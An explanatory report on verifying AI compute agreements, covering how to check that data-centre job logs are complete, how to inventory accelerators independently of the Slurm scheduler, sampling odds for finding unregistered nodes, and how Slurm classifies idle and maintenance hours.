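# Compute running outside the declared scheduler: checking that job logs are complete

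## What a job log leaves out and how large a gap matters

A job log is the record that a data centre's scheduling software keeps of the work it assigns to machines. The operator, meaning the party that runs the site, keeps this log anyway for billing, planning and settling disputes over who got which machines, so anyone checking how a company uses its AI chips would probably ask for it first. Several proposals for agreements on AI rely on such records. The operator declares what its chips did over some period, and an inspector checks the declaration. But a job log covers only the work that passed through the scheduler that wrote it, so it can be accurate and unaltered and still omit other work done on the same machines.

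The chips at issue are accelerators, which are built for the heavy arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. They are installed in servers, called nodes, often eight to a node. A cluster is a group of nodes connected by a fast network so that hundreds or thousands of accelerators can work on one problem. Many people and programs share the same nodes, and the scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to nodes and sets when they run. The declared scheduler is the one whose log the operator has agreed to give inspectors.

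### One job, from submission to log entry

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 32 nodes. She submits a short file with the name of her program, the number of nodes and a time limit of 48 hours. The scheduler gives the request a number and puts it in a queue. Three hours later, 32 nodes come free, and the scheduler reserves them, starts the program and records the time. The program finishes after 41 hours. The scheduler releases the nodes and closes the log entry, which holds the job number, the user, the names of the nodes, the times of submission, start and end, and a code for whether the program ended normally. At eight accelerators per node, the entry covers 32 × 8 × 41 = 10,496 accelerator-hours.

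Nearly everything in that entry describes the scheduler's own decisions about which nodes to assign, to which user, and for what period. The only hint of what the program computed is whatever name the researcher typed in. Accelerators can also run without a job number. If another system had started the same program on the same 32 nodes, the accelerators would have done the same work for the same 41 hours, but the declared scheduler's log would have no line for it. The log might show those nodes as idle or out for repair. If the scheduler did not list them, they would not appear at all.

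### Authentic and complete

Two cryptographic tools, hash chains and digital signatures, protect a log against tampering. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, called a hash, that changes if even one character of the text changes. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so they must rewrite every later entry to hide the change. An inspector who receives the newest hash every night can detect even that, because the rewritten chain no longer matches the hash the inspector holds. A digital signature shows where an entry came from. The signer computes it from the entry and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. A log that passes these checks is authentic, meaning that nobody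 has altered it since it was written.

These tools do catch one kind of omission, because deleting entry 500 after the fact breaks the chain just as altering it would. But a job that never reached the scheduler never got an entry. Entry 500 still follows entry 499, and every hash and signature checks out, however much unlogged work the machines did. A log is complete only if it covers all the work done on the machines in question, and checking the log against itself can't establish that.

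Random sampling has the same blind spot. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the standard formula: if a fraction *p* of the records is false and an inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how many records there are. But checks of a job log are drawn from its entries, so a job without an entry can never be selected, however many checks are made. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling from a record of network traffic instead. Their design taps every data cable between the cluster and the outside world and hashes all the traffic, so the operator does not choose what is recorded.

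Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whether accelerators could keep a complete log themselves by signing a certificate for each piece of work. For the set of certificates to be "comprehensive" as well as authentic, the operator must be unable to delete certificates or avoid producing them. They think secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might achieve this, but that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to hold up against a determined state. For now, evidence that a log is complete therefore has to come from outside the log.

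### Correct and complete declarations

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Under safeguards agreements, states declare their nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies what they declare. In 1991 Iraq, a party to such an agreement, was found to have an entire undeclared nuclear establishment. The agency responded with Programme 93+2, a multi-year effort partly to develop a technical and legal basis for testing whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in May 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it.

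The IAEA's yearly conclusions distinguish between declared nuclear material and all nuclear material. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force in 2024. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, it concluded this only about *declared* material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The IAEA did not yet have the evidence for the broader conclusion about those 61 states, and was not accusing them of anything.

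Baker and colleagues took an IAEA framework as their starting point and reworked it for AI. In their scheme, organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for, and the inspector has separate things to verify:

- Declared uses are accurate: the operator really did the training, or the inference (running a finished model to get answers), that it says it did. Whether that work was *allowed* is a further question.
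- Known data centres are fully accounted for, with no large undeclared use of declared machines.
- No data centres are hidden.

What follows covers accounting for the known data centres. This deserves separate treatment because, as Baker and colleagues point out, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest verification goal, where a rational violator would cheat. An inspector could re-run every logged job and confirm every result, but would gain very little if unlogged jobs went unnoticed.

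Other writers make much the same division. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to publish how much of their computing goes to research, safety work and customers, and auditors to verify the figures. He splits the auditors' task into confirming that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and confirming that none is used outside their view. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verification between hostile states, likewise asks for evidence on individual workloads and, separately, for mechanisms against hidden ones.

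### A site with 10,000 accelerators

A hypothetical site has 1,250 nodes with eight accelerators each, or 10,000 accelerators, and its operator has declared the site's use over 30 days. The job log is authentic, but ten of the nodes are working servers that the declared scheduler does not list.

Each accelerator present for one hour counts as one *installed* accelerator-hour, so over 30 days (720 hours) the site has 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million. *Allocated* hours are those that the scheduler assigned to jobs. *Active* hours are those in which accelerators were computing. The researcher's job above had 10,496 allocated hours. If her accelerators spent three of the 41 hours waiting for data to load and for a crashed program to restart, 256 × 38 = 9,728 of those hours were active.

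Mixing these up causes mistakes in both directions. An inspector who subtracts allocated hours from installed hours gets a large remainder, most of which may be idle time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their compute in GPU-hours and separately estimate the idle part, which consists of spare machines in reserve, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. Its example disclosure puts idle compute at 7%. At the invented site, 7% would be 504,000 installed hours, and somebody has to show that those hours were idle.

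The opposite mistake is to compare total allocated hours with total active hours and assume the log is complete if the first is larger. Suppose a log shows 100 allocated accelerator-hours on a machine, and measurements show 95 active hours. If the logged jobs kept the accelerators busy for only 80 of their 100 hours, the other 15 active hours belong to something else, and the comparison misses them because the logged jobs left 20 allocated hours idle. The hours that matter are active hours that neither a logged job nor documented non-job work, such as a hardware test, can explain.

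### From hours to operations

Rules on AI training often set their limits in operations, the additions and multiplications in a training run. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³. An inspector therefore has to convert the hours missing from a log into operations to know whether the gap matters.

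Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No real program reaches the maximum, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. The share it does reach is its utilization, and 40% is a reasonable working figure for training. One active accelerator-hour then yields

989 × 10¹² operations per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.40 ≈ 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations.

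Dividing by that figure gives the hours that a hidden run would need.

| Operations in the run | Active accelerator-hours needed | Share of the site's 7.2 million installed hours in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 70,000 | 1% |
| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | 10% |
| 10²⁵ | 7.0 million | 98% |
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | nearly ten months of the whole site |

A run of 10²⁵ operations would take nearly the whole site for a month, so an operator could hardly leave it out of the log unnoticed. But even 1% of the site's month is 72,000 hours, or about 1.0 × 10²³ operations, which is enough to exceed a fine-tuning limit like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

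These figures depend on the assumed utilization and peak speed, and if either is higher, a gap can hide more computation. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly reaches about 50% utilization, and one of their cost estimates takes the H100's peak as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is its rate for 8-bit numbers. Under these assumptions, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per active hour, and a run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 2.8 million chip-hours. The same 1% gap could then hide about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. An inspector estimating how much harm a gap could do should therefore assume that a violator would use the chips efficiently.

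A high estimate of utilization is also the cautious choice when an inspector works out how many hours a declared run took. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations and the inspector, assuming 40% utilization, attributes 7.0 million active hours to it. If the operator's engineers reached 50%, the run took only 5.6 million hours, and the operator could hide other work in the remaining 1.4 million even though its declaration was true. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a high estimate. But honest operators with inefficient software may then be unable to account for all their hours.

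Operations are hard to count consistently. Accelerators in training often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when the chips, because of this recomputation, performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who counted what the hardware did would find 5 × 10²⁴ unexplained operations, half of a major training run, even though there was no hidden job. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, warns that ambiguities in counting operations open loopholes in rules that depend on thresholds. Hours of chip use are a cruder measure but leave less room for dispute. Cloud companies already bill by the hour, and it is usually simpler to keep the accounts in hours and convert to operations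 only when judging whether a gap is dangerous.

### How large a gap matters

One per cent of the site's accelerator-hours for the month is nearly negligible against a limit of 10²⁵ operations. Those 72,000 hours could be 100 accelerators running all month or all 10,000 running for about seven hours. A violator would need eight years to complete a 10²⁵ run on 100 accelerators.

But small gaps add up. A training program saves its state at intervals so that it can resume after a crash, and an operator can use the same saved state to spread one run over many months. A 1% gap over twelve months comes to 864,000 active hours, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. An operator with ten such sites could accumulate 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year without exceeding 1% at any site in any month. Combining sites is harder than combining months, because the accelerators in a single training run exchange data constantly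 and long distances slow them down. But much useful work is easy to split between sites, such as generating training data with an existing model or running many small experiments.

Baker and colleagues see a similar problem between their verification goals, where a violator might take some hours from known data centres and some from a hidden one, staying under the limit at each. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each goal at half the overall threshold. They count compute use as "large-scale" only if it involves thousands of high-end chips for multiple months. The lowest reading of that, 2,000 accelerators for two months, is 2.88 million accelerator-hours, or a fifth of the invented site's installed capacity over the same period. Halving the threshold would lower that to a tenth. They chose a coarse scale partly because small violations are hard to distinguish from noise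 when verification relies on sampling and approximation.

It would be tempting to let the instruments decide, and to call whatever they cannot resolve the tolerance. That gets the order wrong. The tolerance has to start from the rule. Take a limit of 10²⁵ operations a year on undeclared training, an operator with ten sites like the invented one, and a buffer that keeps the hidden total below half the limit:

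1. Half the limit is 5 × 10²⁴ operations.
2. At 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations per active hour, that is 3.5 million active hours.
3. Ten sites over twelve months make 120 site-months, which leaves about 29,000 hours for each.
4. Out of 7.2 million installed hours, that is 0.4%.

The limit therefore requires accounts accurate to within 0.4%, even though a 1% gap had seemed acceptable. The ten unlisted nodes could use twice that 0.4% allowance by running all month. For the more efficient violator described above, the allowance falls to about 0.16%.

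Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing measures could reduce the error in a company's compute disclosure to about 6%, even if people try to cheat. Their proposal is meant to slow AI development by moving compute out of capabilities research, and in their example the research share falls from about two thirds to a fifth. A 6% error would not hide a change that large. At the invented site, however, 6% is 432,000 hours a month, or 6 × 10²³ operations, which is too large an error for enforcing Scher and colleagues' limit on fine-tuning.

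The size of gap that can be tolerated depends on the kind of rule. Lifland mentions a cap of 10% on the compute a company may spend on AI research and development. If the cap applied to the invented site alone, it would allow 720,000 accelerator-hours a month, and a 1% gap in the log would let the operator exceed it by a tenth. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares permitting only inference from approved models with permitting training up to a stated number of operations. With a numerical limit, the inspector knows how much hidden training is too much. Any training at all breaks an inference-only rule, so the parties would have to agree on the smallest amount that matters before anyone could say how complete the log must be.

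### Agreements in force in December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 requires operators to account for their accelerator-hours. The nearest diplomatic steps, as reported, do not involve counting accelerators. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported after a September summit in Washington that the two governments would create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen in November, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. SB 53 is law, but it requires transparency and incident reports from developers, not an account of accelerator-hours.

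The technology is also young. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described in August a small group of engineers still working on it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a 1 December overview by someone who disclaims expertise, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training signed now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Some parts do have working prototypes. For instance, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor on 23.4 hours of recorded GPU current, far short of 7.2 million accelerator-hours.

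No inspector has yet reconciled a real site's job log under a treaty. The evidence on whether it can be done comes from proposals, prototypes like Kimpson's, and ordinary data-centre practice, where operators have long had their own reasons to know which machines they own and what they are doing with them.

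## Counting the machines without relying on the scheduler

A scheduler's list of the nodes to which it can send work is not a reliable inventory of the site, because the operator's own administrators decide what goes on it. In Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, a configuration file names the nodes and gives the number of accelerators in each. Slurm sends no jobs to a server unless someone has entered it there or allowed it to register itself. At the invented site, the list and the job log cover the same 1,240 nodes, which have 9,920 accelerators. Both omit the ten unregistered nodes, which together have 57,600 installed accelerator-hours a month.

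Inspectors therefore need to build an inventory from records kept for purposes other than scheduling. The inventory only has to cover the contents of a known building, because finding hidden data centres is a separate task in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

### Five sources for an inventory

The most direct method is for inspectors to walk through the building and record each server's position and the unique manufacturer's serial number on its label. They need to see store rooms, laboratories and loading bays as well as the main halls. The inspectors do the count themselves, but they depend on the operator for access. The count doesn't show what is inside each case, which might hold eight accelerators, four or none. It is also valid only for the day of the visit, and someone can move a label to another machine.

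Purchase and delivery records, such as orders, invoices, shipping papers and warehouse receipts, show which machines should have arrived, often with serial numbers. The operator, the manufacturer and the carrier each keep their own set, and the manufacturer has a financial reason to bill for every server it ships. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose tracing a random sample of exported American chips through their documents from the factory to the final building. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers that are hard to follow. A declared site's purchase records will also miss any servers that the company brings in from another site, leases, or houses for a customer.

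Most data-centre servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a management controller, which lets staff restart a crashed machine remotely. The controller has its own network connection and runs whenever the server has electricity, even if the server itself is switched off. It can be queried for the server's serial number, model and main parts, so inspectors could collect these details from all 1,250 nodes in minutes. However, the operator's administrators run the controllers and can change some of the stored details. A server whose controller has no network cable won't appear in the results.

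Inspectors can also count machines through the network. Every network port on a server has a hardware address, and a switch, the device that connects the servers' cables, keeps a table of the addresses it has seen on each of its own ports. Inspectors can read those tables or use network discovery, which means sending a query to every possible address and seeing which ones respond. They can also count cables. Servers for large training runs often have one fast port per accelerator. In that case, the 1,240 listed nodes, with eight accelerators each, account for 9,920 cables into the switches. If inspectors count 10,000, 80 cables lead to something that is not on the list. The operator controls the switches and could alter their tables, but inspectors can follow a cable by hand. This method misses nodes on switches that inspectors haven't been shown. It also misses nodes with no network connection,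 which can still do useful work because each has eight accelerators.

Every working server also has to draw electricity. The power strips in a rack often have a meter for each outlet, so inspectors can list the outlets that carry a load and ask what is plugged into each. The strips belong to the operator too, although rewiring a rack takes more effort than editing a file. A reading from an outlet does not identify the machine, which could be a storage server with no accelerators, and a machine that is switched off draws almost nothing. (The same meters can also help measure how hard accelerators are working, which is a different use.)

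### Joining the lists

No single identifier runs through all these sources, so inspectors have to join them on three: serial number, network address and rack position.

| Source | Serial number | Network address | Rack position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor count | Yes | No | Yes |
| Purchase and delivery records | Usually | No | No |
| Management controllers | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Switch ports | No | Yes | By following the cable |
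| Power outlets | No | No | Yes |
| Scheduler's node list | No | Through the node's name | No |

A server's management controller usually reports both the serial number and the addresses of the server's network ports, so it can link the physical machine to network records. Suppose one of the ten unregistered nodes sits in rack 87. The serial number on its label matches a delivery from the spring. A controller with the same serial number responds to a query and gives the server's network addresses, and a switch has recorded those addresses on a cable from rack 87. The rack's power strip shows a load on the outlets behind the machine. But no name on the scheduler's list maps to any of those addresses, so the server is working but missing from the declared scheduler.

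Comparing only the totals would be quicker, but it can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the scheduler's list also contained ten old entries for servers that the operator scrapped last year. The list would then have 1,250 entries, matching the 1,250 servers on the floor, even though ten of those servers were missing from the list.

Matching on serial numbers alone has a similar weakness. If the ten unregistered nodes carried copies of the serial numbers of ten registered ones, an inspector who looked up a random 150 nodes would find a match every time. The inspector would see a duplicate only if the sample included both machines of a pair, and the chance of that happening for at least one of the ten pairs is about 13%. If the inventory also lists a rack position for every serial number, a single machine in the wrong place gives the inspector reason to suspect a duplicate.

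### Spares, failed boards and machines awaiting return

Delivery records will normally show more servers than the racks hold. Suppose 1,262 servers reached the invented site, of which 1,250 are in racks, eight are spares in a store room and four have gone back to the manufacturer. These figures add up, but each needs its own evidence. Inspectors can count the spares and put numbered seals on the store room, so that a broken seal at the next visit shows that someone has been in. They can ask the manufacturer, by serial number, whether it received the four returned servers. A machine packed for return but still on site stays in the inventory until someone else has signed for it.

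Failed boards are harder to track, because a node keeps its serial number when a technician replaces an accelerator inside it. The inventory needs a line for each accelerator as well as each node, with the dates the accelerator was installed and removed. Those dates also determine how many installed hours to count. If staff install a spare eight-accelerator node for the last ten days of the month, it adds 8 × 240 = 1,920 installed accelerator-hours. A broken accelerator stays in the installed total while it is still in its node. The count doesn't measure use, so it can't confirm that the accelerator did no work while it was broken.

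Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility, which found that staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At the invented site, that rate would mean 45 replacements a year, or about four a month. That estimate rests on roughly five replacements a year in the fleet studied, so the true rate elsewhere could easily be two or three times as high. But an operator who reported sending away forty failed accelerators every month would need to explain why the number was so high.

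### The direction of the test

Auditors of company accounts test whether listed assets exist by picking entries from the list and trying to find each asset. They test whether the list is complete by working in the other direction, picking assets they can see and looking for each one on the list.

At the invented site, an inspector who starts from the scheduler's list will find all 1,240 nodes where they should be. Whether she checks 50 of them or every one, she will miss the ten unregistered nodes because they aren't on the list. This method can find entries for machines that aren't there, such as the scrapped servers above. To find unlisted machines, she has to choose servers by their position in the building and then look for them on the list.

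The selection must not depend on the operator either. If the inspector draws random positions from a rack map the operator supplies, she can never select a rack that is missing from the map. She should number the rack positions herself, using a building plan that she has checked against the actual rooms.

### How many nodes to check

Let *N* be the number of nodes on the floor, *K* the number that are unregistered, and *n* the number that the inspector picks at random. The hypergeometric formula gives the chance of finding at least one unregistered node:

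1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the chance that the whole sample comes from the registered nodes. For *N* = 1,250, *K* = 10 and *n* = 150, there is an easier way to work it out. The inspector leaves 1,100 nodes unchecked, and she finds nothing only if all ten unregistered nodes are among them:

(1,100 / 1,250) × (1,099 / 1,249) × … × (1,091 / 1,241) ≈ 0.28

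So a sample of 150 has about a 72% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, she needs to sample 323 nodes, about a quarter of the site. The simpler formula for random checks of records gives 70% instead of 72% because it allows for drawing the same node twice.

Ten nodes are an easy case, though. Five running all month would use up the 0.4% allowance for undeclared work, and two would use up the 0.16% allowance that applies if a violator runs the chips more efficiently.

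| Unregistered nodes | Share of installed hours | Chance that a sample of 150 finds one | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | 72% | 323 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 47% | 563 |
| 2 | 0.16% | 23% | 971 |
| 1 | 0.08% | 12% | 1,188 |

Finding no unregistered nodes in a sample of 150 rules out 24 or more at the site with 95% confidence. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 24 nodes are 1.9% of the site, nearly five times the allowance.

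These figures assume that the inspector picks individual nodes. Checking whole racks is much more convenient, but it is less likely to find unregistered nodes if they stand together, as they may well do. Suppose the site has 250 racks of five nodes, and the ten unregistered nodes fill two of them. Thirty random racks also contain 150 nodes, but the chance that they include at least one of those two racks is only 23%.

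When the allowance is as small as two or five nodes, sampling saves little work, so it makes more sense to check every node. A full electronic scan of controllers and switches does this with little effort, and is the better choice when the inspector has good reason to think every node is powered, connected and able to respond. The scan will find servers that an honest operator forgot to register. It is less reliable against an operator who hides nodes on purpose, because hidden nodes are the most likely to be off the scanned network. A sample from the floor can test the scan, but if the scan missed ten nodes, a sample of 150 again has a 72% chance of finding one.

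The alternative is to walk past every machine and read its label. At two minutes per node, all 1,250 would take about 42 hours of work. Three people could finish in two days, marking each server they count so that nobody could move it and have it counted twice. That seems a modest effort for a site of this size. At a site ten times as large, the walk would take ten times as long, but the sample needed to detect the same 0.8% would grow only from 323 to about 370.

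### Checking that a counted machine works

A machine with the right label in the right place may be a fake. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a 2026 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes an indictment over servers allegedly sent to China in breach of export controls. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly set up thousands of "dummy" servers, physical copies that did not work, where the real ones were supposed to be. Some of the copies stood in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025. According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded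 one defendant and a broker preparing for a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce by using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the copies. These are accusations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

A replica distorts a declared site's accounts differently from an unregistered node. Ten replicas would add 57,600 installed accelerator-hours a month to the inventory. The log could show them as idle, and no measurement at the site would contradict it, while the ten real servers could be working somewhere else.

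Avellar and Grunewald cite the case as a reason to physically inspect equipment, both to confirm that it works and to look for tampered labels. They also want inspectors to check their guides' identities, since one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest using them only as a first screen. The stronger check is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with a secret key unique to that chip, and the inspector compares the signature with the manufacturer's record.

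The signature shows that a genuine chip responded, but not that the chip is inside the box in front of her. To rule out a chip elsewhere, she can unplug the node from the rest of the network and connect her own equipment for the test. She can also give the node a computing task. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how networks that buy computing from strangers send out randomly generated tasks with known answers and a deadline, and penalise machines that fail. A replica would fail such a task at once, and a server with fewer accelerators than its label states would probably miss the deadline.

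Inspectors need only a few such tests to uncover substitution on the scale that prosecutors allege. If half the machines in a warehouse are replicas, inspectors who switch on five at random have a 97% chance of finding at least one. A handful of replicas among 1,250 real servers is as hard to find as the same number of unregistered servers, so the same table applies.

### Inspections in practice

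Existing and proposed checks on AI hardware mostly start from a list of declared machines and compare it with what is on site, because they serve other purposes. In the visit that Avellar and Grunewald propose, for example, the company sends in a list of chips with serial numbers, a rack map and its shipping and receiving logs. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. The agency's records add up shipments over time and do not show what a site holds today. It does require operators with a special status called Data Center Validated End User to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

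Avellar and Grunewald consider such visits effective but expensive, and offer cheaper substitutes. An auditor can direct a live video tour, giving the staff unpredictable instructions so that nobody can play a recording or an AI-generated feed. The agency can name a chip at random and ask its owner to ship it to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Chips can also respond to signals from servers at known locations, and the delay limits how far away they can be. The embassy request and the timed signal only work for chips that are already registered. That suits export control, where the worry is that chips have left, but an operator with ten extra unregistered servers would pass both tests every time. The site visit and the video tour are easier to adapt to finding such servers, because the inspector can choose a rack first and look up the serial number afterwards.

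China comes closest to routine inspections of computing capacity. According to Li and colleagues, who work for a Shanghai company with its own metering system, operators report to the government every quarter, random field inspections cover at least a tenth of machine rooms, and provincial communications authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters. Authorities have also run one-off surveys. In April 2025, Shanghai's economy and information commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) ordered companies to report their chip numbers, racks and capacity as of midnight on 31 March. Setting a fixed time is worth copying because it prevents the same machine from being counted at two sites. The commission made each company responsible for its own figures and allowed later changes only in special cases.

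The units are coarse, however. In an earlier notice launching a survey of the city's computing resources for 2024, *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), the commission told companies to register each computing centre with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, or four standard racks, so the invented site would count as some 5,000 racks and its ten unregistered nodes as 40. The national results are totals, such as the end-of-June figure in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), where an EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second. A 1% error in that total would equal about 22,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed, and far more at the slower 32-bit speed that Li and colleagues describe as the basis of the statistics.

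The Chinese system is meant for planning, so none of this makes it a failure. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reported in September that the industry ministry now monitors computing power nationwide, and that officials want to know whether companies can find and use the existing capacity. For that purpose, the more likely problem is probably reported capacity that doesn't exist, and visiting reported machine rooms is a sensible way to find it. But an AI agreement has to deal with operators who report too little, and checking a random tenth of the reported rooms will never reveal a room that nobody reported.

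Electricity meters can help reveal unreported machines, since a machine uses electricity whether or not anyone has reported it. Chinese authorities already visit large computing sites to check their energy use. Shanghai's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), a notice on industrial energy-saving inspections, covers sites with more than 800 standard racks, although the aim is to save energy, not to count machines. A site's electricity meter would probably reveal an unreported hall full of servers, but a few extra nodes would be harder to detect. Ten extra nodes at the invented site would add about 100 kilowatts to a load of over 12 megawatts, which is less than the load may shift when a large job starts or stops.

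## Idle, failed and maintenance hours in the scheduler's records

A scheduler accounts for all the time of every node it lists, including time when the node has no job. At the invented site, it lists 1,240 nodes with 9,920 accelerators, or 7,142,400 accelerator-hours over the 30 days. Any unlogged work on these machines must have run during hours that the records show as idle, failed or under maintenance, or during hours that the log credits to another job. The meanings of "idle", "failed" and "maintenance" depend on the scheduler's software. SchedMD, which develops Slurm, publishes the definitions that Slurm uses.

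### Slurm's categories of time

Slurm's cluster utilization report divides the listed nodes' time into five categories, which should add up to a total called "reported". The definitions below follow *sreport*, SchedMD's manual for the reporting command. The hours are invented figures for one month at the site.

| Category | What it covers | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocated | Nodes with active jobs, or held by an ordinary reservation | 6,220,000 | 87.1% |
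| Down | Failed or drained nodes and, if the site chooses, time when Slurm's central controller did not respond | 86,400 | 1.2% |
| Planned down | Nodes in a maintenance reservation, powered down, or listed for future use | 119,040 | 1.7% |
| Planned | Free nodes while jobs wait that are too large or too long to start | 200,000 | 2.8% |
| Idle | All other time | 516,960 | 7.2% |
| Reported | All time for which Slurm has records | 7,142,400 | 100% |

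An administrator drains a node by telling Slurm to send it no new jobs, usually because the node needs repair. Jobs already on the node can finish, and its time counts as down only after the last one ends. "Planned" time is when Slurm keeps nodes idle for a job waiting in the queue. If that job needs 200 nodes and only 150 are free, Slurm may hold those 150 empty until 50 more become available.

In this month, 922,400 accelerator-hours were not allocated, about 32 times the 29,000 hours a month that the earlier calculation allowed for undeclared work at each site. If the accelerators had been active throughout those hours, they could have done 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors therefore need some evidence that the accelerators did no work during that time.

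The total also needs checking, because the scheduler counts a node's hours only while the node is on its list. If administrators remove a node for ten days, its 1,920 accelerator-hours are left out of the total instead of being recorded as down. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the reported total with one calculated from their own inventory. At the invented site, the reported total is already 57,600 accelerator-hours too low because of the ten unregistered nodes.

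The report also counts ordinary processors unless someone asks for accelerators, and the two figures can differ. On one cluster, described in the mailing-list thread *sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*, Slurm had allocated 43.81% of processor time but 50.36% of GPU time over the same thirteen months. Niflheim's *Slurm accounting*, a guide for administrators from the Technical University of Denmark, notes that Slurm does not record GPU allocations until someone adds them to its configuration, so some sites may have no GPU figures.

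### Maintenance reservations

According to SchedMD's *Advanced Resource Reservation Guide*, a reservation holds particular nodes for chosen users over a set period. Administrators often reserve the whole machine for maintenance, and how those hours count depends on two flags. MAINT marks the reservation as maintenance, and IGNORE_JOBS lets administrators create it while jobs are still running on the nodes.

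Suppose the invented site reserves all its listed nodes for 12 hours, or 119,040 accelerator-hours. For three of those hours, staff submit test jobs that occupy every accelerator, which takes 29,760 hours. The same events can appear in the report in three ways:

| Flags on the reservation | Allocated | Planned down | Idle or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAINT only | 0 | 119,040 | 0 |
| MAINT and IGNORE_JOBS | 29,760 | 0 | 89,280 |
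| Neither | 119,040 | 0 | 0 |

With MAINT alone, the test jobs still have entries in the job log, but the utilization report counts their hours as part of the reservation. An inspector who adds up the log will therefore get 29,760 more hours than the report shows as allocated. Without either flag, the report shows more allocated hours than the log, because it counts 89,280 hours in which no job ran as allocated.

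Reservations with both flags are common enough to matter. BIH's documentation for its German biomedical cluster, *Reservations / Maintenances*, shows one that covered 236 nodes for two days in September 2021. By SchedMD's definitions, none of those 11,328 node-hours of announced maintenance would have counted as planned down. Inspectors therefore need the list of reservations with their flags. Slurm provides this in a separate report, which gives each reservation's full length even when part of it falls outside the requested period.

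### Allocated time and active time

None of these categories measures what a chip did. Slurm can record GPU activity for individual jobs, but SchedMD notes that the utilization report shows these readings as zero even when the job's own record has a value.

Jobs can use much less processor time than the scheduler allocates to them. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) contains the records of nearly 45 million jobs from a French physics computing centre. On the centre's main group of machines, Slurm allocated 69% of the available processor time over the year, but jobs used only 41%. These were ordinary processors running many small jobs, so the figures are weak evidence about AI training. Administrators can also choose the capacity that a scheduler records. This centre configured Slurm with about 30% more memory than its machines physically had, because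 users tend to request more than they need.

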